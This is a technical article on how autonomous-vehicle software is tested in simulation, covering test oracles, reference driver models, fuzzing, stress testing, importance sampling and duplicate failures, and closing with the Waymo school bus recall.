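| | 0 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in run A | 31 m | 26 m | 23 m | 28 m | 23 − 20 = 3 |
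| Distance in run B | 31 m | 22 m | 18 m | 25 m | 18 − 20 = −2 |

Run A met the requirement with 3 metres to spare, and run B violated it by 2 metres. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also uses a positive value to mean that the run satisfied the requirement throughout. The size of the value is useful too, for instance for deciding which tests to rerun first.

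For "eventually", a program takes the largest margin instead of the smallest, because one good moment is enough. For two requirements joined by "and", it takes the smaller of the two scores. This can be misleading when the units differ. Suppose run A also stayed 1 km/h below the speed limit. The combined robustness is the smaller of 3 and 1, which is 1. If the speed margin is given in metres per second, the combined robustness falls to 0.28, although the car drove the same way. The choice of units can change which requirement determines the score, but it can't turn a pass into a fail. Engineers can reduce the problem by dividing each margin by a typical value for that quantity.

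The formula may also demand the wrong thing. If another driver cuts in 18 metres ahead, the car violates "always at least 20 metres" before it has had a chance to react. A fairer requirement gives it time to drop back:

always (if *d*(*t*) < 20, then eventually within 5 seconds *d* ≥ 20).

Judged at the four moments in the table, run B meets this requirement because the distance is back to 25 metres five seconds after the low point. Run B therefore passes this formula after failing another that also looked reasonable.

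Errors in formulas are hard to spot. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to check whether sets of temporal-logic formulas would keep a player safe and let it complete its task in a simulated game of capture the flag. On average, they were right 45% of the time, and they tended to approve formulas that were wrong. It therefore seems sensible to try a new formula on a few runs that an engineer has already watched and judged.

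### Traffic rules as formulas

Traffic law is an obvious source of requirements, and researchers were translating it into temporal logic before 2025. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work by Maierhofer and colleagues on the rules for interstates (2020) and intersections (2022). A speed limit is easy to translate, but laws also contain words like "sufficient". Suppose a rule requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. One way to formalise it is

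*d*_safe = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) − *v*_ahead²/(2*a*_ahead),

where *t* is the reaction delay, and *a* and *a*_ahead are the rates at which the two vehicles can brake. If both travel at 50 km/h and brake equally hard, a delay of 0.5 seconds gives a safe distance of 6.9 metres. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s² and the car behind at only 6 m/s², the answer is 11 metres. A car that follows at 9 metres therefore obeys the law or breaks it, depending on numbers that the engineer had to choose.

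Rules also have exceptions, and an oracle that checks only whether a car crossed a solid line will fail the car even if it had to cross to get round a broken-down van. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes logics that represent obligations, permissions and prohibitions, which can help with such conflicts. It also describes formulas for yielding and right of way at intersections without signals, but notes that extending them to complex urban scenes remains difficult. Some researchers now use language models to translate the text of traffic rules into logic. A quick human review may miss a bad translation, since people in the experiment by Siu and colleagues often misjudged formulas.

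### Would a competent driver have crashed too?

A test can account for unavoidable crashes by rerunning the same situation with a simulated human driver instead of the software. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) connects this idea to a proposed UN regulation, under which an automated system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A crash was preventable if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it.

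The result then depends on the model of the driver. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes two models based on UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. In the simpler one, the driver starts braking at 6 m/s² 0.35 seconds after the time to collision falls below a threshold. In the other, the driver first releases the accelerator and then brakes increasingly hard, reaching 7.59 m/s² after 0.6 seconds of braking. These values suit a dry road. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, no car can brake harder than about 3.9 m/s². An engineer who randomises the road surface must also limit the reference driver's braking, or the test will count unavoidable crashes against the software.

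Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, measured how much the choice of driver model matters. Their program, CARS, steers another vehicle into conflict with a car driven by a learned planner, in traffic scenes from the nuScenes dataset. After each crash, they kept the other vehicle's path fixed and replaced the planner's response with that of a reference driver. They attributed the crash to the software only if the reference driver avoided it. The three reference models were the Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes harder as danger grows, a Japanese model of a competent driver, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which defines safe distances. The table gives the share of crashes that each model avoided, for CARS and two older generators:

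| Reference model | CARS | SafeSim | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 88.7% | 44.8% | 7.3% |
| Japanese model | 79.7% | 44.8% | 5.8% |
| RSS | 97.1% | 44.8% | 6.1% |

More than 90% of STRIVE's crashes would be poor evidence against the software under any of the three models. CARS does better, which is less surprising because Xiao and colleagues designed it to produce avoidable crashes. All three models avoided 73.8% of the crashes from CARS, and all three failed to avoid 2.2%. The models disagreed on the remaining 24%, so whether the software was at fault in those crashes depended on which model the tester had picked.

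These reference drivers can only brake along the original path. In tests at roundabouts, where a driver might avoid a crash by steering, the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided only 57.5% of the crashes. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that real drivers also steer when braking alone won't prevent a collision. A test that uses a model that never steers will therefore pass software that should have swerved.

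*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes Waymo's reference driver as sober and always watching the conflict. This model can steer as well as brake. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome, whereas a human has to choose one without knowing the result. In reconstructions of fatal collisions, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake. Matching it is a demanding standard, since all human drivers look away sometimes. But Waymo required its software to match the model only across groups of similar scenarios, so a group could pass with some individual failures in it. The model is Waymo's own, and parts of its application relied on expert judgement.

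Cruder rules take less computation but are more prone to error. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side, or more space ahead than *v*²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres. At 50 km/h, the second condition requires 16.3 metres. The formula leaves out reaction time and assumes good grip. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, braking alone takes 24.6 metres, so the rule would label some unavoidable crashes on wet roads as avoidable. By this rule, 39.8% of the generated collisions were avoidable when CARLA's built-in autopilot drove, and 84.1% when a learned controller did.

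Testers can also remove impossible cases beforehand. Liu and colleagues left out cases that required harder braking than any human driver used in recorded traffic. This is fair to the software, but it may discard useful tests, because an ADS might react faster than those drivers.

### Comparing two runs

Even without knowing how fast a car should drive in fog, an engineer can say that more fog shouldn't make it drive faster. A statement like this, about how the output should change when the input changes, is called a metamorphic relation. To use it, the engineer runs a test, changes one condition, runs the test again and compares the results, without needing to know the right answer for either run.

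Testers use the method on other kinds of software too. *DeepRoad* (2018) illustrates it with the sine function: anyone can check that sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*) without knowing the value of either. For a network that turns camera images into steering angles, the corresponding relation was

steering(changed image) = steering(original image),

where the change might be added snow or rain. Demanding exact equality causes many false alarms, as *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) found for object detection, where results drift slightly even when nothing is wrong. Engineers therefore allow a tolerance, which is one more number to choose. *DeepTest* (2017) limited its checks to changes that should barely affect the steering, such as small rotations, rain and fog, and its authors still had to look for false positives by hand.

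*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses relations for whole driving situations. Rain, darkness or a pedestrian ahead should reduce the car's speed. When the car is avoiding an obstacle, its steering should stay the same if its speed changes. That last relation can only hold for small changes in speed. On a curve with a radius of 50 metres, a car at 50 km/h has a sideways acceleration of 3.9 m/s². At 100 km/h, the same curve would need 15.4 m/s², about twice what tyres can provide on dry asphalt, so good software has to steer differently.

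Even the relation about fog can be wrong. Suppose a car in clear weather sees a queue from 100 metres away and slows early, reaching 30 km/h by 65 metres from the queue. In fog, the car drives at a prudent 40 km/h, sees the queue at 60 metres and stops comfortably. At 65 metres, it is going 10 km/h faster than in clear weather, so a comparison at that point reports a violation. Comparing the speeds on an empty road would avoid this. A relation can also hold when both runs are bad, for example if the car does 70 km/h past a school in both sunshine and fog.

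In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used language models to derive relations from 110 German and Californian traffic rules. Three experts rated over 93% of the relations favourably. One exception, derived from a rule about speed limits, was that a car should slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which makes no sense if it is already driving at 40. Another, derived from the rule that green means go, was that a car should keep its current speed at a green light, so a car waiting at the junction would never leave. The researchers added a step that matches each relation to suitable situations.

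### How often do people agree with the oracle?

Liang and colleagues also checked their verdicts against human judgement. They edited recorded driving scenes to add objects or change the weather, generated short videos from the results, and had six neural networks predict speed and steering. Fifteen licensed drivers then looked at 118 pairs of original and altered videos and judged whether the predicted driving was reasonable. The shares of all judgements were:

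| | Drivers objected | Drivers did not object |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation met | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The relations gave the same result as the drivers in 66.2% of cases. Given how often each flagged a case, they would match about half the time by chance. The drivers considered a third of the violations false alarms, and the relations missed 39% of the cases the drivers objected to. In one false alarm, the researchers had added snow and the car kept its speed, which the drivers considered safe enough. In one miss, they had added a red light. The car slowed down, as the relation required, but the drivers expected it to stop.

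The drivers also didn't agree well with each other. Their kappa was 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the altered videos were blurry or unnatural, which may have affected the drivers' judgement. The experiment tested networks that predict speed and steering from images, not a complete ADS in closed-loop simulation, so these error rates may not apply to commercial testing.

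An earlier experiment tested a much simpler oracle, which fails a car only for leaving its lane. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, show a car that passes under this rule while running a red light. They had 50 people watch simulated drives, partly through virtual-reality headsets, and rate their safety from 1 to 5. The participants rated passing runs as safer than failing ones. Obstacles on the road made failing runs feel less safe but had no significant effect on the ratings of passing runs. The participants also felt safer when they could control the car's speed, so their ratings did not depend only on how the software drove.

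## How do test generators find failures that random sampling misses?

Measuring how often a one-in-a-million failure happens takes about 100 million random runs, because nearly all of them end safely and the program doesn't use their results to choose later runs. A guided generator uses each result to choose the next test. It runs a scenario, scores how close the car came to failing, changes the scenario and runs it again, keeping the changes that brought the car closer to failure. It repeats these steps until the computing time runs out.

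A test generator can use minimum distance, time to collision or robustness to decide which changes to a test to keep, because these scores change gradually as a run gets more dangerous. Pass or fail is a poor score for this purpose because it treats missing a pedestrian by half a metre the same as driving down an empty street.

In the crossing pedestrian example, the car travels at 50 km/h and starts braking after 0.5 seconds. The score is the distance left to the pedestrian when the car stops, and a negative score means a collision.

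| Scenario | Distance to the pedestrian | Friction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 m | 0.8 | 25.8 m |
| B | 30 m | 0.7 | 9.0 m |
| C | 40 m | 0.5 | 13.4 m |
| D | 30 m | 0.5 | 3.4 m |
| E | 26 m | 0.5 | −0.6 m |

A, B and C are random draws. The program drops A, combines the distance from B with the friction from C to make D, and then moves the pedestrian 4 metres closer to make E, which ends in a collision. Random sampling would have found a collision about as fast, since roughly a third of all draws end in one. Guided search is faster when a failure needs several unusual conditions at once and having only some of them already worsens the score. If the car drives perfectly until the last condition is in place, guided search does no better than random sampling.

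### Fuzzing and evolutionary search

Fuzzing is an established way to test ordinary programs by feeding them randomly altered input until they crash. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2021), who worked in Baidu's security team, applied it to driving in *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing*. They tested Apollo, the open-source ADS that Baidu develops.

Hu and colleagues' tool, ASF, starts from a few scenario files, called seeds. Each file lists the map, the route, the other vehicles, the traffic lights, the time of day and the weather. ASF mutates a seed by changing some of these values. The result must still be a scene that the simulator can load, so ASF can't flip arbitrary bits in the file as an ordinary fuzzer can. If the car then drives over a part of the road that no earlier run reached, ASF keeps the new file to mutate further. After a collision, it analyses the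 moments before the crash to decide which party was at fault. Hu and colleagues ran ASF on Apollo 5.0 in the SVL simulator and found several flaws, all of which were gone in version 6.

ASF keeps scenarios because they are new, even if they aren't dangerous. Evolutionary search instead gives each scenario a fitness score based on how dangerous it is. The program runs a population of scenarios, selects the fittest, and produces the next generation by combining pairs of them (crossover, as in D) and altering single values (mutation, as in E).

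Later test generators follow the pattern of two older tools, AV-Fuzzer (2020) and DriveFuzz (2022). AV-Fuzzer guides its search using the distance the car could travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop. DriveFuzz looks for poor driving more generally, using the minimum distance and how often the car loses grip or brakes, accelerates or turns hard. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) cites averages of 50 failures in 1,000 simulations for AV-Fuzzer and 19 violations in six hours for DriveFuzz. These figures don't show which tool is better, because one budget is measured in simulations and the other in hours.

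Summarising a run in a few numbers can hide the most interesting part. *SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) gives the example of a car that brakes hard twice at a junction, first with 5 metres to spare and then with 7. The minimum distance is 5 metres whether or not the second near miss happens. DriveFuzz counts both hard stops but doesn't record when or where they occurred.

SimADFuzz uses a neural network to estimate the probability of a violation from every vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and heading over time. Yang and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 short simulations. A scenario's fitness also depends on the minimum distance, the number of different violations, and a second model's prediction from the shape of the road. SimADFuzz favours scenarios that no other scenario beats on all four measures, rather than adding the measures together, so a scenario that stands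 out on only one can survive.

When SimADFuzz mutates a scenario, it removes vehicles that barely moved or kept driving away from the tested car, and replaces them with vehicles on new random routes. It chooses new weather at random. The tool therefore searches much more directly for traffic that approaches the car than for rain or lighting that causes failures.

Yang and colleagues gave four fuzzers six hours each to test InterFuser, a learned driving system that came second on CARLA's public leaderboard. They used one CARLA town, with two other vehicles and ten pedestrians. SimADFuzz found 35 violations, TM-Fuzzer 26, DriveFuzz 18 and AV-Fuzzer 3. (The paper also gives SimADFuzz's lead over DriveFuzz as 27, which would mean DriveFuzz found 8.) In 20 of the 35 violations the car crossed a solid line, in 11 it got stuck, and in only 4 it collided with something. In one collision, at night,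 InterFuser detected a moving object, then failed to recognise the pedestrian and didn't brake.

The comparison probably overstates SimADFuzz's advantage. Two violations counted as different if they happened more than 30 metres or 10 seconds apart, so the same fault at two junctions counted twice. SimADFuzz also changes the tested car's route, and its runs covered 61% of the town's road points. AV-Fuzzer keeps the route fixed and covered only 3%, so it had few places to find violations that counted as different. It is fairer to compare SimADFuzz with a version of itself that uses random selection and mutation. In three hours, the full tool found 24 violations and the random version found 14.

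### Searching around a near miss

Most fuzzers change the start of a run, but Naziri and Stocco's tool, Foresee, starts partway through one. It takes a run that ended without a failure and looks for moments when another road user came close to the car, crossed its path, or would have come close if the car had driven slightly differently. It then cuts out a few seconds around each of the riskiest moments and reruns them with small changes, such as a faster vehicle or a different steering angle.

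Naziri and Stocco tested Foresee in CARLA on InterFuser and Transfuser, another learned research system, using 103 and 111 routes, respectively, that the systems had completed without a failure. They chose up to four moments per route, extracted the 10 seconds around each, and ran four variants of every clip. On average over three repetitions, they found 122 collisions using moments chosen by Foresee, 88 using moments chosen by SelfOracle, a program that flags unusual camera images, and 53 using random moments.

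Most of that gain came from InterFuser, where Foresee found 94 collisions and random choice found 33. On Transfuser, they found 28 and 21, a very small difference compared with the variation between runs. For InterFuser, the researchers also tested clips starting at every second of every run, which led to 233 collisions. Foresee found 40% as many with far fewer simulations. It probably missed less than 60% of the real problems, because clips starting one second apart can contain the same near miss.

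Foresee can also be used after another fuzzer. After two rounds of DriveFuzz, Naziri and Stocco ran Foresee on the routes where DriveFuzz had found no failures, and the number of failures found rose by up to 94%.

Missed obstacles can be an early sign of trouble even when the car never comes close to hitting anything, as when the software overlooks a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) presents SimsV, a tool that searches for such cases. SimsV compares the simulator's complete list of obstacles with those Apollo 7.0 detected, and prioritises scenes with more missed obstacles. The whole ADS drives in each scene, so the researchers could also see whether a missed obstacle led to dangerous driving. Some of the resulting scenes ended in collisions.

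Pham and colleagues also tried guiding the search by which parts of Apollo's neural networks were active. Recording this activity took so much computing that they had to slow the simulator to a fifth of real time. At normal speed, the recording would have made Apollo skip sensor data and miss obstacles.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system could fail. Engineers first used it on systems that prevent aircraft collisions. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's walking speed or an error in a lidar distance measurement. It learns which disturbances to choose through reinforcement learning, trying different ones, receiving numerical rewards and adjusting its choices to increase the total reward.

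A typical reward is

*R* = Σ log *p*(*x_t*) − penalty,

where *x_t* is the disturbance at step *t* and *p*(*x_t*) is its probability, or its probability density if it is a continuous quantity. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum is higher for a more likely sequence. The penalty applies only if the run ends without a failure, and it is larger the further the car stayed from one.

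If lidar errors follow a normal distribution and are independent from one step to the next, an error of *x* standard deviations lowers the reward by *x*²/2, apart from a constant that is the same for every run of equal length. A single error of 4 standard deviations lowers the reward by 8, while four errors of 1.5 standard deviations lower it by 4.5 in total. If both sequences make the car hit the pedestrian, the program learns to choose the second, which is *e*^3.5, or about 33 times, more likely. Adding no lidar errors avoids these reductions but incurs the penalty for not causing a failure, so the penalty has to be large enough that causing one gives a higher reward.

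This ranking is accurate only if the model of the disturbances is accurate. If fog causes errors that last for seconds, for example, four similar errors in a row are far more likely than calculated. The result also is not a failure rate, because the program finds one likely route to a collision, and many less likely routes could together account for more of the risk.

Without the probability term, the same learning method can train other road users to behave like attackers. Liang, Cheng and colleagues used such a tester, adapted from a tool called GARL, in *From Particles to Perils* (2026). Simulated vehicles could keep their lane, accelerate, brake or change lanes, and they earned more reward the closer they were to the tested car. Across four CARLA maps, between 19% and 28% of runs with Apollo 8.0 ended in a violation. These percentages measure how well Apollo copes with vehicles that try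 to get close to it, which few real drivers do.

### Importance sampling

If a search finds 100 failures in 1,000 runs, the car doesn't necessarily fail in 10% of drives, because the program chose dangerous conditions on purpose. Importance sampling corrects for that choice. Let *p* be the probability of a scenario in real traffic and *q* its probability in the test generator. Each failure then counts as *w* = *p*/*q* failures instead of one, and the estimated failure rate over *n* runs is

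(1/*n*) × the sum of *w* over all failed runs.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply with probability 0.0005 in real traffic, and the generator raises this to 0.5. Each run with a cut-in then gets a weight of 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001. If 1,000 runs contain 100 failures, all with this weight, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.001/1,000 = 0.0001. The counts give the same result, since about 500 runs included the cut-in, a fifth of those failed, and a fifth of 0.0005 is 0.0001.

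The standard error of this estimate is about 9.5% of its value. Plain random sampling would need about 1.1 million runs to reach the same precision, and its first 1,000 runs would have a 90% chance of containing no failures.

When other road users make several decisions during a run, the run's weight is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. Weights can then differ widely, and a few runs can dominate the result. If one of the 100 failures had a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.001, the estimate would rise sixfold, to 0.0006. A failure gets such a high weight when the generator produces it too rarely relative to how often it happens in traffic. If the generator never produces a kind of failure, such as one that needs fog, the estimate leaves it out and the standard error doesn't reflect the omission.

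Changing the driving software doesn't invalidate the method, because *p* and *q* describe the traffic around the car. But a generator trained to find the old version's failures may rarely produce the conditions in which the new one fails. The new estimate would then be less precise, so engineers may have to retrain the generator.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined importance sampling with reinforcement learning in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*). They used data from ordinary driving to train simulated drivers to choose when to make a hostile manoeuvre. At most moments on the road, nothing another driver does could cause a crash, so the simulated drivers learn little from them. The researchers removed these moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why they called the method "dense".

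They then tested a real automated car on a motorway track and an urban track, surrounding it with simulated vehicles. They reported reaching an unbiased result 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than by testing in ordinary traffic. If that gain applied to a failure that happens once in a million runs, the test would need between 1,000 and 100,000 runs instead of 100 million. However, the result is unbiased only relative to the model of ordinary traffic, so a model based on dry roads gives a failure rate for dry roads.

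Some later generators were designed to create dangerous scenarios rather than to measure a failure rate. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these, SEAL (2024), which combined reinforcement learning with human driving skills. Another is CARS, the generator of avoidable crashes from the previous section. Engineers can use such crashes to improve the software, but they can't calculate a failure rate from them without the probabilities *p* and *q*.

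### Scenarios written by language models

Crash reports and traffic rules describe situations that an engineer might not think of, and language models can turn these texts into tests. The model typically identifies the road layout, the road users, their movements and the weather, then describes them in a fixed template or a scenario language such as Scenic. Another program converts the result into a form the simulator can run.

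Accident reports rarely contain all the numbers a test needs. A report might record that a van turning left hit a cyclist on a wet road, without giving either speed. Hu and colleagues observed that typical accident reports describe the static scene, while test designers have to choose the speeds, positions, light and weather themselves. A language model that writes a test from a report also has to supply these missing values. If it writes ranges instead of exact values, a fuzzer can search them for the values that cause a failure, rather than testing a single guess.

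Zhou and colleagues warn that a generated scenario can read well and still contain movements that no vehicle could make. Software can catch many of these errors before a computationally demanding simulation starts. It can check that the scenario file is valid, that the map contains the required kind of junction, that no two vehicles overlap, and that the movements are physically possible. Suppose a scenario has a van move 3.5 metres sideways into the next lane in half a second. Even if the van accelerates sideways for half that time and slows for the other half, it needs 4 × 3.5/0.5² = 56 m/s², while tyres on dry asphalt allow only about 8 m/s². The software can reject the scenario or lengthen the manoeuvre to at least 1.3 seconds.

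A scenario can pass all of these checks without testing the situation in the report. For example, the cyclist might clear the junction before the van arrives, and the simulation would still run without an error. A trial run can reveal this if the program checks that the cyclist and the van come into conflict. Checking that the scenario matches the original text is harder, so it seems sensible to have someone watch a sample of the simulations as well as read the generated scripts.

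There is little evidence that scenarios generated by language models find more failures than other methods do. Liang and colleagues compared their own tool, PToP, with TARGET, which uses a language model to generate tests from traffic rules. They ran both on Apollo and Autoware in CARLA. In six hours, PToP found an average of 91 violations (collisions, lane departures and unexplained stops), and TARGET found 40.5. Counting violations favours a tool that looks for as many as possible over one that tries to test many different rules. The two approaches could still be combined, with a language model writing the seed scenarios and a search tool varying them.

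Zhou and colleagues found that all the surveys they reviewed described validating scenarios as a major challenge, because there are no standard measures of a scenario's quality or relevance. They also say that the claims for Txt2Sce, a tool that generates scenarios from text, need independent confirmation.

### Many copies of one failure

Critics often object that guided search keeps finding the same failure. In the pedestrian example, scenario E is a collision at 26 metres. The search could then find collisions at 25.9 and 25.8 metres, all because the road is slippery and the pedestrian is close.

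In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed the planning code of Apollo 7.0 to find out which driving situations can follow one another. They created 712 seeds by combining 30 of these transitions with different movements of one other vehicle. A genetic search expanded the seeds into 20,635 tests in the SORA-SVL simulator. Of these, 520 ended in a collision, an unwanted standstill, or a failure to complete the trip or an emergency manoeuvre.

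Using Apollo's internal messages, the researchers grouped the 520 failures into 156 cases and then, by hand, into 15 root causes. The causes averaged 35 failures each, but one, a failure to complete a turn at an intersection, accounted for 88. Another, in which Apollo drove into a stopped vehicle, accounted for only 2, so an engineer who fixed the most frequent failures first would have reached it last.

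Some of the duplicate failures had a small cause. For example, Apollo would change lanes only if the centres of the two lanes were less than 3.8 metres apart. When it had to change between lanes whose centres were 3.88 metres apart, it stopped instead. The researchers attributed 50 of the 520 failures to this cause. They patched it and three others, and the failures disappeared. Removing a whole group of failures with one correction is better evidence of a common cause than similar positions or speeds.

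Kim and colleagues compared SafePlanner with random testing by counting distinct causes of failure, so that repeated failures from the same cause wouldn't inflate the result. In nine hours, SafePlanner found 10 causes. Random testing found 4, and it found no new ones after the third hour. Replacing SafePlanner's starting scenarios with random ones reduced its count to 7, and so did removing the genetic search. In this experiment, the starting scenarios mattered as much as the search.

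PToP attempts to prevent duplicates while the search is still running. To choose a starting scene, it generates random candidates and measures how far each is from the most similar scene already tested. It takes the candidate with the greatest such distance. It then adjusts the starting positions and headings of the most threatening road users, which it treats as particles. A small neural network, retrained after each run, predicts how hazardous a position is. The particles move towards greater predicted hazard while pushing one another apart. The move for particle *i* is

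the average over all particles *j* of (*k_ij* × pull_*j* + push_*ij*).

pull_*j* is the direction in which the predicted hazard rises fastest at particle *j*, and *k_ij* is close to 1 when particles *i* and *j* are near each other and close to 0 when they are distant. push_*ij* moves particle *i* away from *j* and fades when they are far apart. Statisticians call this method Stein variational gradient descent. PToP also keeps the particles at least one lane width apart.

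Pushing road users apart only affects one scene at a time, so it can't by itself keep the generator from producing ten similar scenes. The generator has to prevent that through its choice of starting scenes. Consistent with this, when Liang and colleagues picked the starting scenes at random instead, the average difference between failing scenes fell from 0.32 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the level of older tools.

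In the main experiment, they tested Apollo 8.0 in CARLA with 20 other road users. Each tool had 400 runs per map, which took six hours, and they repeated the experiment four times. MOSAT and GARL choose starting scenes by genetic search. KING starts from random positions and then moves road users in the same way as PToP, so it is the best comparison for the effect of the starting scenes. The table gives the share of runs with a violation:

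| Map | PToP | MOSAT | GARL | KING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small town | 23.1% | 19.4% | 18.1% | 21.0% |
| Motorway | 18.3% | 15.7% | 15.0% | 15.2% |
| Countryside | 30.1% | 24.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| City | 19.8% | 17.4% | 17.9% | 17.1% |

PToP had the highest share on every map, but its lead over KING was only 2 to 4 percentage points. The paper's largest reported gain, 27.68%, is the relative difference between 18.1% and 23.1%, or 5 percentage points. In 4 of the 12 comparisons, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The violations included collisions, crossing a solid line, and standing still for more than 15 seconds.

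In this comparison, Liang and colleagues measured diversity by where the road users started and how much of the map the failures covered, and PToP did better on both. They didn't count root causes, and failures in different places can have the same cause. When they tested Autoware, for example, they suspected that many collisions came from a known problem with detecting stationary or slow vehicles in CARLA. Spreading those vehicles across a map would increase the measured diversity without revealing a second fault.

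### Failures that couldn't happen on a road

A test generator that favours danger too strongly can also produce implausible scenes. When Liang and colleagues made PToP's pull towards hazard five times as strong, the particles collapsed into one cluster and the road users were unrealistically stacked.

Limits on what a generator may change prevent the least realistic tests, but they have to reflect what people do. Naziri and Stocco describe Foresee's changes as realistic by design because they stay within the limits of the CARLA simulator. Those limits allow any steering angle from full left to full right, and a driver who might turn the wheel that far when parking is unlikely to do so at 50 km/h.

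Liang and colleagues showed 30 experienced drivers 12 randomly chosen videos of scenarios generated by PToP and asked how realistic the other vehicles' movements were. The median rating was above neutral for every video, and the mean was below neutral for only one. The drivers agreed well with one another (weighted kappa 0.71). Some still objected to vehicles that kept changing lanes, or to two vehicles that collided while both were changing lanes. The drivers saw no recordings of real traffic or scenes from other tools for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether PToP's scenarios are more realistic than those from other tools.

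Adaptive stress testing and importance sampling both use probabilities to account for how plausible a scenario is. An extremely unlikely swerve lowers the reward in adaptive stress testing and adds almost nothing to the estimated failure rate in importance sampling. Both methods need a good model of how often people swerve.

An implausible scene can still reveal a real fault. If the software fails when a van cuts in impossibly fast, an engineer can slow the van to a speed seen in traffic and run the test again. If the car still crashes, the van's impossible speed wasn't the cause, and the slower version is a better scenario to keep.

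## Why can one change alter driving in unrelated situations?

A search finds failures in one version of the software. The next version may fix them but drive worse in situations where its developers didn't mean to change its behavior. Two recall reports describe such cases, one involving Waymo's robotaxis and the other Tesla's driver assistance. Manufacturers file these reports with NHTSA when a vehicle has a safety defect.

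### Robotaxis that drove past school buses

When a US school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Under Texas law, for example, other drivers must stop and remain stopped. Waymo's cars also have features that keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. These features conflict with the need to remain stopped if the software calculates that a car waiting for a school bus is in the bus's way.

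In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this conflict to its software release of 20 August 2025. The features for priority vehicles already existed, but the release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. While yielding to a school bus, a car could now calculate that it might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

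| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September–14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 traffic citations that the company links to the defect |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
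| 30 October | A safety committee decides on a correction outside the normal release schedule (a hotfix) |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo reported no collisions from the defect. The recall came after the repair, and because Waymo owns all the cars, no customer had to do anything. The last citation dates from three days before Waymo finished installing the hotfix in stages, so that car may not have had it yet.

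The failure was rare per mile. According to NHTSA, Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, it drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November, and received one citation per 1.5 million miles. If the failure happened only as often as the citations, a 100,000-mile test of the new version before release would have had a 94% chance of missing it. The true rate was probably higher, since police don't catch every car, but even at five times the citation rate the chance would be 72%.

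A simulator can put a school bus in every run, so it is much better suited to finding this failure than ordinary driving. But the software must also calculate that the car is in the way, and a simulated bus just standing at the kerb may not trigger that calculation.

### Other causes of the same behaviour

NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a different incident in which a Waymo car passed a school bus. The car came out of a side street, stopped beside the bus, then drove around the front of it while students were getting off. Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle (Insurance Journal, 2025). If so, changing the priority between waiting and clearing the way would not have prevented this incident.

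Sources also count the incidents differently. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 passings documented by the Austin school district alone. Waymo's count of 12 includes only citations that it linked to the defect. According to The Washington Times, the district said five of the 19 passings happened after Waymo had told it that a software update had resolved the problem.

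A Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the hotfix, in a case that involved a human error. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car, with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which was on the other side of the road. It then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people advise the cars from a distance. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

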